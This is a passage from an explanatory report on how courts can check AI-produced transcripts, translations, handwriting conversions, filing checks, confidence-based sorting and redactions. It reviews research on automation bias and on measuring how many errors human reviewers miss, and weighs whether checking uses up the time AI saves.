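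The average error rate can also be low even when a tool does badly with one speaker. If the tool gets 2% of words wrong for the people who do 90% of the talking, and 12% wrong for the only other speaker, a witness whose speech was affected by a stroke, the overall rate is still only 3%. The formula also leaves out who said each word, so attributing a "yes" to the wrong person doesn't count as an error.

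#### Text that nobody said

Transcription tools sometimes write whole sentences that nobody said. In the best-known study of this, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that roughly 1% of the transcripts (about 130) contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions (about 50 clips) as harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority.

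Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This matters in court because witnesses often pause before a difficult answer. An invented sentence of 12 words adds only 0.13 percentage points to the word error rate for a 9,000-word hearing. For a stretch of silence, the rate is undefined because it is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

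Researchers have since run Whisper on recordings with no speech, where any text must be an invention. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of these recordings. The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, phrases that belong in film subtitles, or markers for applause. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) got text from the same version for 86.88% of their recordings. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose.

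Researchers have found partial remedies. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal calculations and cut their rate to 27.33%, but the model then made slightly more errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% by another method. Other speech recognition systems have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them wrote text for between 25% and 29% of files that contained only noise, while the researchers' own system did so for 4.5%.

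None of these figures is an error rate for court hearings, and most of the recordings were unlike courtroom audio. The test set in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, for instance, has 1,810 clips, of which 600 are music and only 42 are room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. A product may also cut out silent stretches before the model receives the recording. Courts have published little about transcription errors in their hearings. Legal Cheek reports that the judiciary in England and Wales piloted AI for transcription, among other uses, but gives no accuracy figures.

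*Calm-Whisper* treats text that a tool invents while someone is speaking as a fairly minor problem, since reviewers can usually recognise it and filter it out. An applause marker in the middle of a bail hearing is easy to spot, but acknowledgements, which are among the most common inventions, can be harder. If a lawyer asks, "So you knew the brakes were faulty?", and the witness stays silent, an invented "yes" would look like an ordinary answer.

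A court can run a simple version of the no-speech test itself by recording an hour in a courtroom where nobody is speaking, with the ventilation on and someone occasionally shuffling papers or closing a door, and giving the recording to the tool. The correct transcript is blank, so nobody has to write an answer key.

The court should also ask the vendor which model the product uses. Developers have trained other models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that a defect in Whisper can spread this way. These models may not have the defect to the same degree. *Calm-Whisper* mentions a finding that Distil-Whisper is less prone than the original Whisper to invent text on long recordings.

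#### Checking a transcript against the recording

The American guidance that treats transcription as moderate risk requires a person to verify each transcript, and that person needs the recording. The following procedure is for an hour-long hearing.

1. Keep the recording at least until the time for an appeal has passed, and note which tool and version produced the transcript.
2. Replay the passages that the tool marks as doubtful, those where people talk over each other, and any words that the transcript places in a long pause.
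3. Check every name, number and negation against the recording. The clerk can take the spelling of names from the case file.
4. Listen to the disputed testimony from beginning to end with the transcript open.
5. Send the transcript to both sides and give them a date by which to report errors.

If the transcript contains 150 names, numbers and negations, and each takes ten seconds to replay, the third step takes 25 minutes, compared with at least an hour to listen to the whole recording.

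The quicker check has a serious weakness because a clerk who searches the transcript for "not" will miss any line where the tool left the word out. This is why the fourth step matters, and why a clerk should listen to the whole hearing if an appeal is likely to depend on what someone said.

To narrow the search, the court could run the recording through a second tool that uses a different model, then have a simple program list every place where the two transcripts differ. The list will include any line where only one tool dropped a "not", but if the witness mumbled the word, both tools may have dropped it and the line won't be listed. Two products are also more likely to make the same mistake if they share a model or if their models both learned from Whisper's transcripts.

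AI transcripts are relatively easy to check at the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans. The court gives judges' chambers AI transcripts of oral arguments on request and is considering publishing them with a disclaimer, according to Cayce's slides. It already posts the recordings on its website and YouTube shortly after each hearing, so anyone who doubted a line could listen to it. Appeal arguments are also an easy case because the speakers are mostly lawyers and judges, and no witness testifies.

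The Los Angeles Times reports that certified court reporters are in short supply. Two legal aid groups say that courts in Los Angeles County and elsewhere keep no verbatim record of many proceedings, which can limit appeals. For a tenant who wants to appeal an eviction, an imperfect AI transcript may be far better than no transcript. But the court should keep the recording as well, because without it she can't prove that the transcript is wrong.

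#### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Attorney General set up a task force to study speech-to-text technology in every state and federal court. The Senate bill, S. 4154, and a U.S. House of Representatives bill of the same title, H.R. 7997 (2026), both date from 19 March 2026.

The task force would have 15 members, four of them federal employees. The other 11 could not work for or take money from any company that sells AI. They would have to include a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defect in the court record.

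Its report would be due 18 months after it started work. The bill lists 15 matters for the report, several of which bear directly on checking:

- whether the technology makes transcripts less accurate
- whether it alters what people say if they have an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment
- whether a transcript should carry a label, possibly a permanent one, saying that such technology created or modified it
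- whether the file should record the tool, its version and any changes that the tool made

The bill does not require the task force to test any tools. Without tests, the task force would have to answer the first two questions from other people's research. If Congress passed the bill tomorrow, the report could still be 20 months away, including up to 60 days for the Attorney General to set up the task force. The bill sets no rules for courts in the meantime, but a court can start recording the tool and version in each transcript now.

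### Translations

A clerk who speaks only English can't verify a translation from Spanish by reading it. She may notice a sentence that makes no sense, but language models rarely produce such sentences. If the translation is fluent but wrong, she can't check it against the original because she doesn't understand Spanish.

Some people try to get round this with back-translation. They have a tool translate the English text back into Spanish and compare the result with the original. This can show that the first translation dropped a paragraph or changed a date, but it misses any error that the second translation undoes.

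Translating a tool's output back into the original language can fail to reveal an error. In Spanish law an *embargo* is a court's seizure of property to secure a debt, but in English an embargo is usually a ban on trade. If the tool translates "El juez ordenó el embargo de la casa" as "The judge ordered the embargo of the house", the English is misleading, yet translating it back gives exactly the original Spanish.

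Words with several meanings cause the same problem. "Vi a su hermano" can mean that the speaker saw his brother, her brother or your brother, and the tool has to pick one. If it picks "I saw his brother", the back-translation is again "Vi a su hermano", which matches the original even if the witness meant "her brother". The translated transcript would then place the wrong man at the scene.

Back-translation also raises false alarms, because the second translation can introduce its own errors. A clerk who sees a difference can't tell which translation caused it without help from someone who reads Spanish.

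She can still do part of the work herself by comparing the numbers, dates, case references and most names, which look much the same in both texts, and by counting the paragraphs. If the original has 31 paragraphs and the translation has 30, something is missing. These checks take a few minutes and should come first, so that a bilingual colleague can concentrate on the meaning.

How much the bilingual colleague should read depends on what the translation is for. If a clerk only needs it to send a letter to the right department, a rough version is good enough. If it's evidence, or someone will rely on it to know what a court has ordered them to do, a qualified translator should compare the whole text with the original.

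Translating out of English is riskier for the clerk, because she can't read what she is sending. For routine notices, a translator can approve a template once, and staff can then fill in only the name, date and courtroom. The tool isn't used day to day, so nobody has to check its Spanish each time.

### Handwritten filings

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal courts' AI task force, described this in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. People without lawyers, who often write by hand, brought 49% of the court's appeals last year.

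The court received 9,544 new appeals in fiscal year 2025, according to the Ninth Circuit's *2025 Annual Report*. If the 49% applies to that total, about 4,700 appeals a year come from people without lawyers. Thomas says the conversion saves staff time and helps with access to justice, since the court can now read and understand what these people have filed. This is a real benefit, because a judge who can barely read a petition may miss its best argument, but the account gives no error rate for the conversion.

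Checking a transcript of handwriting is much easier than checking a translation, because anyone who reads English can compare the typed text with the original. A page takes perhaps two minutes to compare in full. If there isn't time for that, the clerk should at least check dates, names, case numbers and the relief the writer asks for.

Errors that make sense are the hardest to notice. A person who can't read a smudged word usually leaves a gap or a question mark. A tool that uses a language model may instead fill in a likely word, such as "June" where the writer put "Jan". A court could ask its vendor to make the tool mark doubtful words instead of guessing them. The clerk can then check those words first, though the tool can also misread a word without marking it.

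Errors become harder to trace when one tool's output goes into another. The Fifth Circuit plans to scan all its incoming mail, convert it to digital text and have AI summarise filings from people without lawyers, listing the parties, key dates and requested relief. If the conversion misreads a handwritten 8 June as 3 June, the summary will repeat the wrong date. A clerk who checks the summary against the converted text will miss the error, so she has to check the date against the scan of the handwritten page.

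### Filing checks

Thomas also said that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against procedural and technical requirements. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have described how their programs work.

When a lawyer uploads a brief at the Fifth Circuit, a program scans it and lists "Critical" and "Minor" errors in a pop-up window. In one of Cayce's examples, the brief had the wrong case number. In another, a citation to the record used a semicolon instead of a comma. The program counts that as critical because it would stop the court's software from linking the citation to the right page. It listed a possible fault in the signature on a certificate as minor.

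The lawyer can correct the brief or file it anyway. A deputy clerk then reviews the results and decides whether to reject the brief. According to Cayce's slides, the court does not reject briefs automatically or for minor errors. Lawyers can also check a draft before filing by using "Check My Brief" on the Fifth Circuit's website.

The Sixth Circuit's *Brief QC Program* (2025) works in much the same way, and the court is unusually open about the program's mistakes. The program may wrongly flag a brief when it finds no exact or close match for a required section, or when nearby text interferes. Filers who think a flag is wrong should file anyway. The program also misses some problems, so the clerk's office still reviews briefs by hand.

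This description sounds more like a rule-based program than a language model, and the guide never calls it AI. If the program works by matching text, staff can find out why it flagged a heading, and a programmer can add the wording it failed to recognise.

#### Two kinds of mistake

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a filing that has a defect, and a false rejection when it flags a filing that is in order. Making the checker stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. For example, a checker that accepts only the exact heading "Statement of the Issues" will flag a brief headed "Issues Presented". A more lenient checker will accept both headings, but it might also accept a brief that only mentions the issues in passing.

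The two courts limit the harm from both false rejections and false acceptances. A false rejection does a lawyer little harm, because the program can't refuse the brief and a person makes the decision. For a filing made on the last day, the Fifth Circuit offers an automatic three-day extension, except in expedited appeals, and the Sixth Circuit offers a single two-day extension. Either would help someone whose faint signature the checker had missed. Staff in the clerk's office are supposed to find false acceptances.

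Staff can quickly check a flag about something on the page. The Fifth Circuit's program links to the problem, so a deputy clerk can see a wrong case number in seconds. The program gives no link when it can't match the problem to a page, such as when a section is missing. The clerk then has to look through the brief to confirm that the section isn't there under another name.

Clerks still review every brief, so the main gain is that lawyers correct errors before anyone else has to deal with them. According to Ohio Appeals, the Sixth Circuit sent more than 700 deficiency notices in 2024, which delayed cases. The number of notices since June 2025 would show whether the program has helped. The court could also record how often a deputy clerk overrules a flag, which would give it a false rejection rate at no extra cost.

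The Fifth Circuit's draft check may not help everyone because it requires an electronic filing account. A prisoner who mails a handwritten brief gets no warning and learns about a defect only when the court writes back.

#### Checking names for conflicts of interest

The Fifth Circuit also uses AI to find cases in which a judge may have to step aside. Each side files a certificate that lists the people and companies with an interest in the case. Docketing clerks used to copy out the names and compare them with the court's records of judges' conflicts, which in some cases took hours. The tool now does this in seconds and produces a table of exact matches and possible ones, such as a company name spelled differently. The clerk still decides what to do about each match.

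The clerk can open the matches to check whether they are real, but she can't find a missed match that way. A missed match is more serious than a false one, since a judge with shares in one of the companies might hear the appeal. The tool could fail to copy a name from the certificate, or fail to connect "J. R. Smith & Sons" with "Smith Holdings". The clerk can check for the first failure by asking for the full list of names the tool extracted and counting them. If the certificate has 60 names and the list has 57, she looks for the other three. Only someone who knows that the companies are related can catch the second failure.

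### Sorting filings by confidence score

Courts can let software handle some items without review if they know how often it makes mistakes. The Fifth Circuit has not done this. Its tool answers a fixed set of questions about motions for more time, including who filed the motion, whether the other side objects and whether the court has granted extensions before, and an attorney then acts on the motion. Cayce's slides describe the answers as consistently accurate but give no percentage.

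Many sorting tools attach a confidence score to each filing to help a court decide which ones to review, which a single percentage for all filings couldn't do. In the small classifier for extension motions, a filing with "extension" and "deadline" scored 92%, and one that also contained "dismiss" scored 65%. The court picks a threshold, accepts the tool's answer above it and sends everything below it to staff.

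A clerk's office might receive 2,000 filings a day and use a tool that sorts 97% of them correctly and sends the other 60 to the wrong queue. Suppose 1,600 filings score above the threshold and the tool sorts about 99.5% of these correctly, so eight errors get through. Staff review the remaining 400 filings, which contain the other 52 errors. They find an error in about one of every eight filings, instead of the one in 33 they would find by reviewing everything. At two minutes per filing, the review takes a little over 13 hours of staff time a day, compared with almost 67 hours for all 2,000.

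The office could choose a different threshold. The figures in the first and last rows below are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which errors become more common as scores fall.

| Filings accepted without review | Errors that get through | Filings sent to staff | Errors among them | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 3 | 800 | 57 | 26 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,600 | 8 | 400 | 52 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
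| 1,800 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Moving from the second row to the first adds more than 13 hours of work a day and stops five errors. The extra work is not worthwhile if a misplaced filing only waits an extra day, but it may be if the filing is a request for protection from a violent partner. The office can also set different thresholds for different types of filing, or have a person review every emergency motion whatever its score.

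#### Whether the scores are right

A confidence score of 99% doesn't guarantee that the tool is right about 99 of 100 filings with that score. If the legislature creates a new kind of petition that contains the words "extension" and "deadline", the classifier may label it an extension motion with a high score because it has never processed a petition of that kind.

The office can check the scores one range at a time. A clerk sorts by hand 200 filings that the tool scored between 90% and 95%, and the office counts how many the tool got right. If the tool got about 185 right, the scores in that range are reasonable. If it got 150 right, the scores are too high and the threshold needs to be raised. The office should repeat this for each range, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

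#### Sampling the accepted filings

Staff never open the 1,600 accepted filings in their ordinary work, so the office needs another way to find out whether the 99.5% figure still holds. Suppose a clerk checks 100 randomly chosen accepted filings each day without first looking at the tool's answer.

At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 filings contains no errors about 60% of the time, so she finds nothing on most days, and a day without errors is weak evidence that there is no problem. Over 20 working days she checks 2,000 filings and should find about ten errors. The interval calculation for test results then gives a true rate between about 0.3% and 0.9%, or roughly four to 15 errors a day. The 20 samples take almost 67 hours, about as long as reviewing every filing on a single day.

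The sample is better at detecting a sudden change. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, the clerk should find about ten errors in the first week instead of the usual two or three. She would rarely find that many at the old rate, so the office should send all filings back to staff until it knows the cause.

About 160 errors get through over the same 20 days, and the sample catches only ten. It also provides little information about rare filings. If two of the eight daily errors are emergency motions in the ordinary queue, there will be 40 over the 20 days, and the sample will probably include only two or three. A simple program that searches every accepted filing for "emergency", "urgent" and "stay" would find many more, though it would also flag some filings that are already in the right queue.

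### Redactions

When a tool blacks out private details, a missed name usually does much more harm than an unnecessary redaction, because the court can't undo a disclosure. Too much redaction also does harm, since the public can't follow a judgment that is mostly blacked out, but the court can restore a street name that didn't need protection.

A plain count of errors does not show the difference. Here are invented results for one tool at two settings, on documents with 5,000 mentions of protected names.

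| Setting | Names missed | Unnecessary redactions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacts only when fairly sure | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Redacts when in any doubt | 5 | 1,500 | 1,505 |

The first setting makes a tenth as many errors, but the second is the better choice if a missed name is more than about 31 times as harmful as an unnecessary redaction. (The two settings do equal harm when 50*w* + 100 = 5*w* + 1,500, where *w* is the harm of one missed name relative to one unnecessary redaction.) For a protected witness, the ratio is surely far higher. If a clerk takes five seconds to check and remove each unnecessary redaction, all 1,500 take only about two hours.

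A success rate for individual mentions can also be misleading, because a single miss reveals the name. Suppose a judgment names a child 20 times and the tool has a 99% chance of catching each mention. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one in five such judgments would identify the child. A court should therefore ask a vendor what share of documents had no misses.

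The check should concentrate on the text that is still visible. A clerk who goes from one black box to the next can confirm that each was justified, but she won't find the name that has no box. A better order is this:

1. Before she opens the redacted version, she lists the people and details that the court must protect, using the case file.
2. She searches the redacted document for each of them, including nicknames, initials and likely misspellings. For scanned or handwritten pages, where a search may find nothing, she has to read.
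3. She reads all the visible text for details that identify someone indirectly. "The only dentist in the village" can be as revealing as a name.
4. She tries to select and copy the text under several black boxes. Some programs only draw a rectangle over the words and leave them in the file.
5. She looks at the file's name, properties and comments, which may still contain what she has removed from the page.
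6. If a mistake could put someone in danger, a second person repeats the third step before the court publishes the document.

The second step is reliable for names on the list because an ordinary search doesn't depend on the redaction tool's judgement. But it can't find a person nobody thought to list, such as a neighbour who appears once, on page 88, as the owner of the house where the witness is staying. Only someone who reads the page is likely to realise that the neighbour's name gives away the address.

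## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps

A clerk can read every page of a redacted judgment and still miss a neighbour's name that the tool failed to redact. Research on people who review automated output suggests that clerks will often miss such errors, particularly if the tool is usually right. Most rules for court staff assume that clerks will notice them.

### Automation bias and rare errors

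Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, affects careful people too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced the bias to limited attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot on their minds, as a clerk does when reviewing summaries between phone calls.

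According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people who watch for rare signals also detect a smaller share of them the rarer the signals become and the longer they watch. Errors in AI output can be rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which AI summaries of clinical records had hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that rate, a reviewer would check about 29 cases for every omission.

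A more accurate tool may therefore reduce missed errors by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose a summariser's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and reviewers who used to catch 80% of the errors now catch only half because they so rarely find any. Missed errors fall from 20 per 1,000 summaries to 10. If the reviewers had stayed as alert as before, missed errors would have fallen to 4.

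Fluent text makes this worse because it gives the reader no reason to slow down and can make a wrong answer seem about as well justified as a right one, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A record of good output may also make people less careful, though the evidence on this is mixed. A clerk who has checked 50 summaries and found no errors has little reason to expect one in the next.

### Experiments on reviewers

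Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. The workers had to say whether each figure was correct. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others. The results come from the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

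Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the task's rules, even though those rules appeared on every screen. Staff in a clerk's office might similarly notice a wrong case number more often than a deadline that the tool calculated under the wrong rule.

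Seeing three correct figures at the start did not make workers less careful later. This counts against the idea that a good record makes reviewers complacent, although three figures is a short record. However, Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Workers with a low opinion of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference.

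Nobody in that experiment had to watch for rare errors, because most of the seven figures were wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items.

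*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI's estimate. The key threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

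Court staff may catch more errors than online workers because they know the work and are accountable for it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 3.9% of cases among cadets at the US military academy at West Point and in 9.0% among the general public.

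But experts may also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-generated clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, so the gap doesn't show how many errors the clinicians missed. No published study seems to have made a similar comparison for court staff or measured what share of the errors in AI output they catch.

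### Two rates for measuring reviewers

Williams points out that measuring appropriate reliance takes two rates: how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often she catches wrong output.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 summaries and 5% of them, or 50, contain a material error. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct summaries accepted | Wrong summaries caught | Errors that remain | Correct summaries sent back | Right decisions overall |
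|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Checks carefully | 98% | 70% | 15 | 19 | 96.6% |
| Suspects everything | 80% | 90% | 5 | 190 | 80.5% |

A court that looked only at the last column would hardly notice the difference between a careful reviewer and one who never opens a filing. The suspicious reviewer leaves the fewest errors but sends back 190 good summaries, which someone has to check again. That may be worthwhile if a judge will rely on the summaries, but not if they only help staff find a file.

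Many offices could easily report how often their reviewers accept outputs without changes. Williams warns that a high rate may come from a reliable tool or from a lenient reviewer. For example, a reviewer who never checks anything has an acceptance rate of 100%.

### A second reviewer

The careful reviewer misses 15 errors. If a colleague with the same 70% catch rate then reviews the summaries, and the two miss errors independently, the colleague finds 10 or 11 of the 15, leaving 4 or 5.

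In practice, reviewers tend to have trouble with the same errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are wrong dates, which both reviewers always find, and 25 are omissions, of which each finds 40%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall. But the 15 errors left after the first review are all omissions, so the second reviewer finds only six and nine remain.

More errors will remain if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's ticks and assumes the checking is done. The lawyer and the judge who let invented cases through in *Shahid v. Esaam* may have relied on each other in this way. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first review, and it helps if the two work differently. One can trace each statement in the summary to a page of the filing, while the other reads the filing and lists what a summary should contain.

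Staff should look into anything that either reviewer flags. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, adding more people's judgments usually reduced misses, except when each person already missed more than half of the targets. If three people each independently have a 55% chance of missing an error, a majority vote misses it about 57% of the time. If one objection is enough to trigger a closer look, they miss it only 17% of the time, but they also look into more false alarms.

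A second review takes much more time per error caught than the first. At 30 minutes per summary, each review of 1,000 summaries takes 500 hours. Reviewers catch 35 errors in the first round, or about 14 hours per error. In the example with the omissions, they catch six in the second, or about 83 hours per error. Most courts will want to reserve second reviews for documents that could affect a ruling or put someone in danger.

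Software would be a much cheaper second reviewer, but it may miss the same errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a study in which language models caught planted insertions six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A court can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the output they check and counting how many they catch. Counting only the real errors they find doesn't show how many they missed. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

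A supervisor could take 50 summaries she has already checked, put one error into each and mix them in with the ordinary work over three months. Reviewers should know that this happens but not which summaries she has altered. She keeps a list of the altered summaries and their correct versions, and removes every altered one before anyone can file it.

If reviewers catch 35 of the 50 errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. The result also depends on which errors she chooses. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study would have done very well on a test with only confused digits and poorly on one about the rules. She should plant the kinds of error the tool actually makes, including omissions, which she can create by deleting a sentence.

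Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. This would fit the research on rare targets but has not been tested in courts.

#### Deciding when to withdraw the tool

The court should decide in advance how many errors it can accept. If it allows at most 20 flawed summaries per 1,000 after review and the tool produces 50, reviewers have to catch at least 60% of them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors in a test, their true catch rate could still be as low as 56%, so the supervisor should plant more errors. If they catch only 20 of 50, their true rate is unlikely to be above about 54%, and the court should stop using the tool for that task until the tool or the review improves.

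### Other ways to help reviewers

Reading the source before the AI output may help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. This doesn't remove the problem, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still gave up 38 right answers.

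A clerk who has no time to read a 300-page filing can still skim its headings and list the five or six points she expects in the summary before she opens it.

Some evidence suggests that seeing AI output early does less harm than feared. In a randomised study of about 100 upper-level law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, using AI at the start of a project did not impair later comprehension of the material, according to TaxProf Blog. AI use tended to improve weak first drafts but made the best ones worse. However, a student who understands a case well can still miss errors, such as a summary's omission of one of the arguments.

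**Limiting the volume.** Research on attention supports shorter sessions and fewer interruptions, but it doesn't give a daily number of summaries that would suit every court. A court can still calculate how much staff time its reviews need. If 1,000 summaries arrive over 20 working days and each needs 30 minutes, reviewing them takes 25 hours a day, or more than three people. If the court gives them all to one clerk, the clerk has less than ten minutes for each, even if court policy requires thorough review. Judges face similar pressure. Saxena reports panellists as saying that some judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning.

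A checklist can remind a reviewer to look for what is missing, but the evidence for it is weak. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study had the rules in front of them and still missed most of the errors that depended on those rules. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI system had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A checklist could have the same effect if reviewers only have to tick boxes. It is better if they have to give the page on which the claimant states the relief she wants, because they must open the filing to find it.

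Reporting an error should take little effort. Beck and colleagues required some workers to correct each figure they rejected, and these workers let more wrong figures through. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Letting reviewers flag a summary without having to rewrite it would still make sense for a court that mainly wants to catch errors.

**Training.** Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. Training on the tool moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take a lot of work to check, and towards tasks such as improving a text. This shift reduces the number of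 difficult checks, but it doesn't show that the judges got better at spotting errors.

Showing staff real mistakes may help them catch errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and those who already checked more may have been more likely to find invented citations. A court could train staff on errors from its own tools, then plant similar ones a month later to see whether staff catch more of them.

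### Correcting an error found late

Some errors will get past every reviewer. Suppose a lawyer tells the court in September that a summary from June left out her client's request to amend his claim, and that the judge read the summary before ruling. The court should do four things.

1. **Correct the record openly.** Staff replace the summary but keep the old version, marked as withdrawn, with a note of what was wrong and when they changed it. If they overwrite it, nobody can later tell what the judge read.
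2. **Tell the people affected.** The judge needs to know first, then both sides and anyone else who received the summary, such as an appeal court. Whether the omission could have changed the ruling is for the judge to decide after hearing from the parties. A clerk shouldn't stay silent because she thinks that it made no difference.
3. **Look for the same error elsewhere.** If the missing request was on a scanned page, staff should find every summary of a scanned filing that the same version of the tool produced. If there are 40 and each takes an hour to check, this is about a week's work for one person. Until they know the cause, they should stop using the tool on scanned filings.
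4. **Find out why the review missed it.** The clerk's note may show that she checked the dates but never listed the relief requested. The court can then change the procedure and add the filing to its test set.

The parties are often the most likely to find a late error. The R Street Institute notes that litigants pointed out the mistakes in the two orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew. A court should give parties a simple way to report errors, with a named person who has to reply.

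Correcting the text may not be enough. According to a judge quoted by Saxena, the Sixth Circuit vacated the result in *United States v. Johnson-Ferris* and appointed a new lawyer for the defendant after a lawyer's AI tool invented quotations and attributed them to real cases.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

All this review takes time. Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, introduced the term "verification-value paradox" in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value is often negligible. Net value here is the time and money saved minus the time and money spent on checking. He calls the paradox a hypothesis in his column *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

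*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no time studies to support the paradox. It adds that lawyers have always had to check junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing, even with checking. It refers to a study of firms that use these tools but offers no time measurements of its own. Whether the paradox holds seems to depend mainly on how long a check takes compared with doing the task by hand.

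#### An administrative task

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 checks that a language model made on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention because they were either correct or contained an obvious error, such as a misplaced digit.

If an official needs a minute to do each check by hand, an application with 35 checks takes her 35 minutes. With the tool, she still has to look at all 35, because she doesn't know in advance which 76% it got right. Looking at only the other 24% would take about eight minutes. If the tool shows her the relevant line of the application, so that each check takes 20 seconds, she needs about 12 minutes for all 35 and saves 23. The paradox doesn't hold here, because confirming an entry is much quicker than finding it.

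#### A legal task

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives a hypothetical example of legal research that would normally take ten hours. An AI tool does it and returns 25 citations, and the lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the claim. This checking could take eight hours or more by the article's guess, at about 19 minutes per case.

A lawyer who did the research herself would also have read the cases, so most of those eight hours aren't extra work. But the tool saves her only two hours of searching. She can lose part of that to an invented case because, as a commenter on the Slaw article points out, she may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist. Checking 25 cases also won't reveal an important one that the tool missed. To find it, she has to do her own search, which takes up the two hours she saved. On these figures, Yuvaraj is about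 right.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) notes that public defenders who wanted to verify an AI tool's review of video evidence would have to watch hours of footage, which defeats the purpose of using the tool.

#### Evidence from whole courts

The Pakistani experiment suggests that AI can save courts time overall. In districts with a median share of judges who had JudgeGPT and were trained to use it, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Appeals fell slightly. Mehmood and colleagues treat appeals as a measure of quality, but an unnoticed error wouldn't lead to an appeal, so part of the gain could come from judges checking less than they should.

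*AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who don't check their AI output properly pass the work on to others, including judges and administrative staff. For example, a law firm might save three hours on a brief, while a court clerk spends two hours finding out that some of the cases it cites don't exist.

### Who gets the blame when review fails

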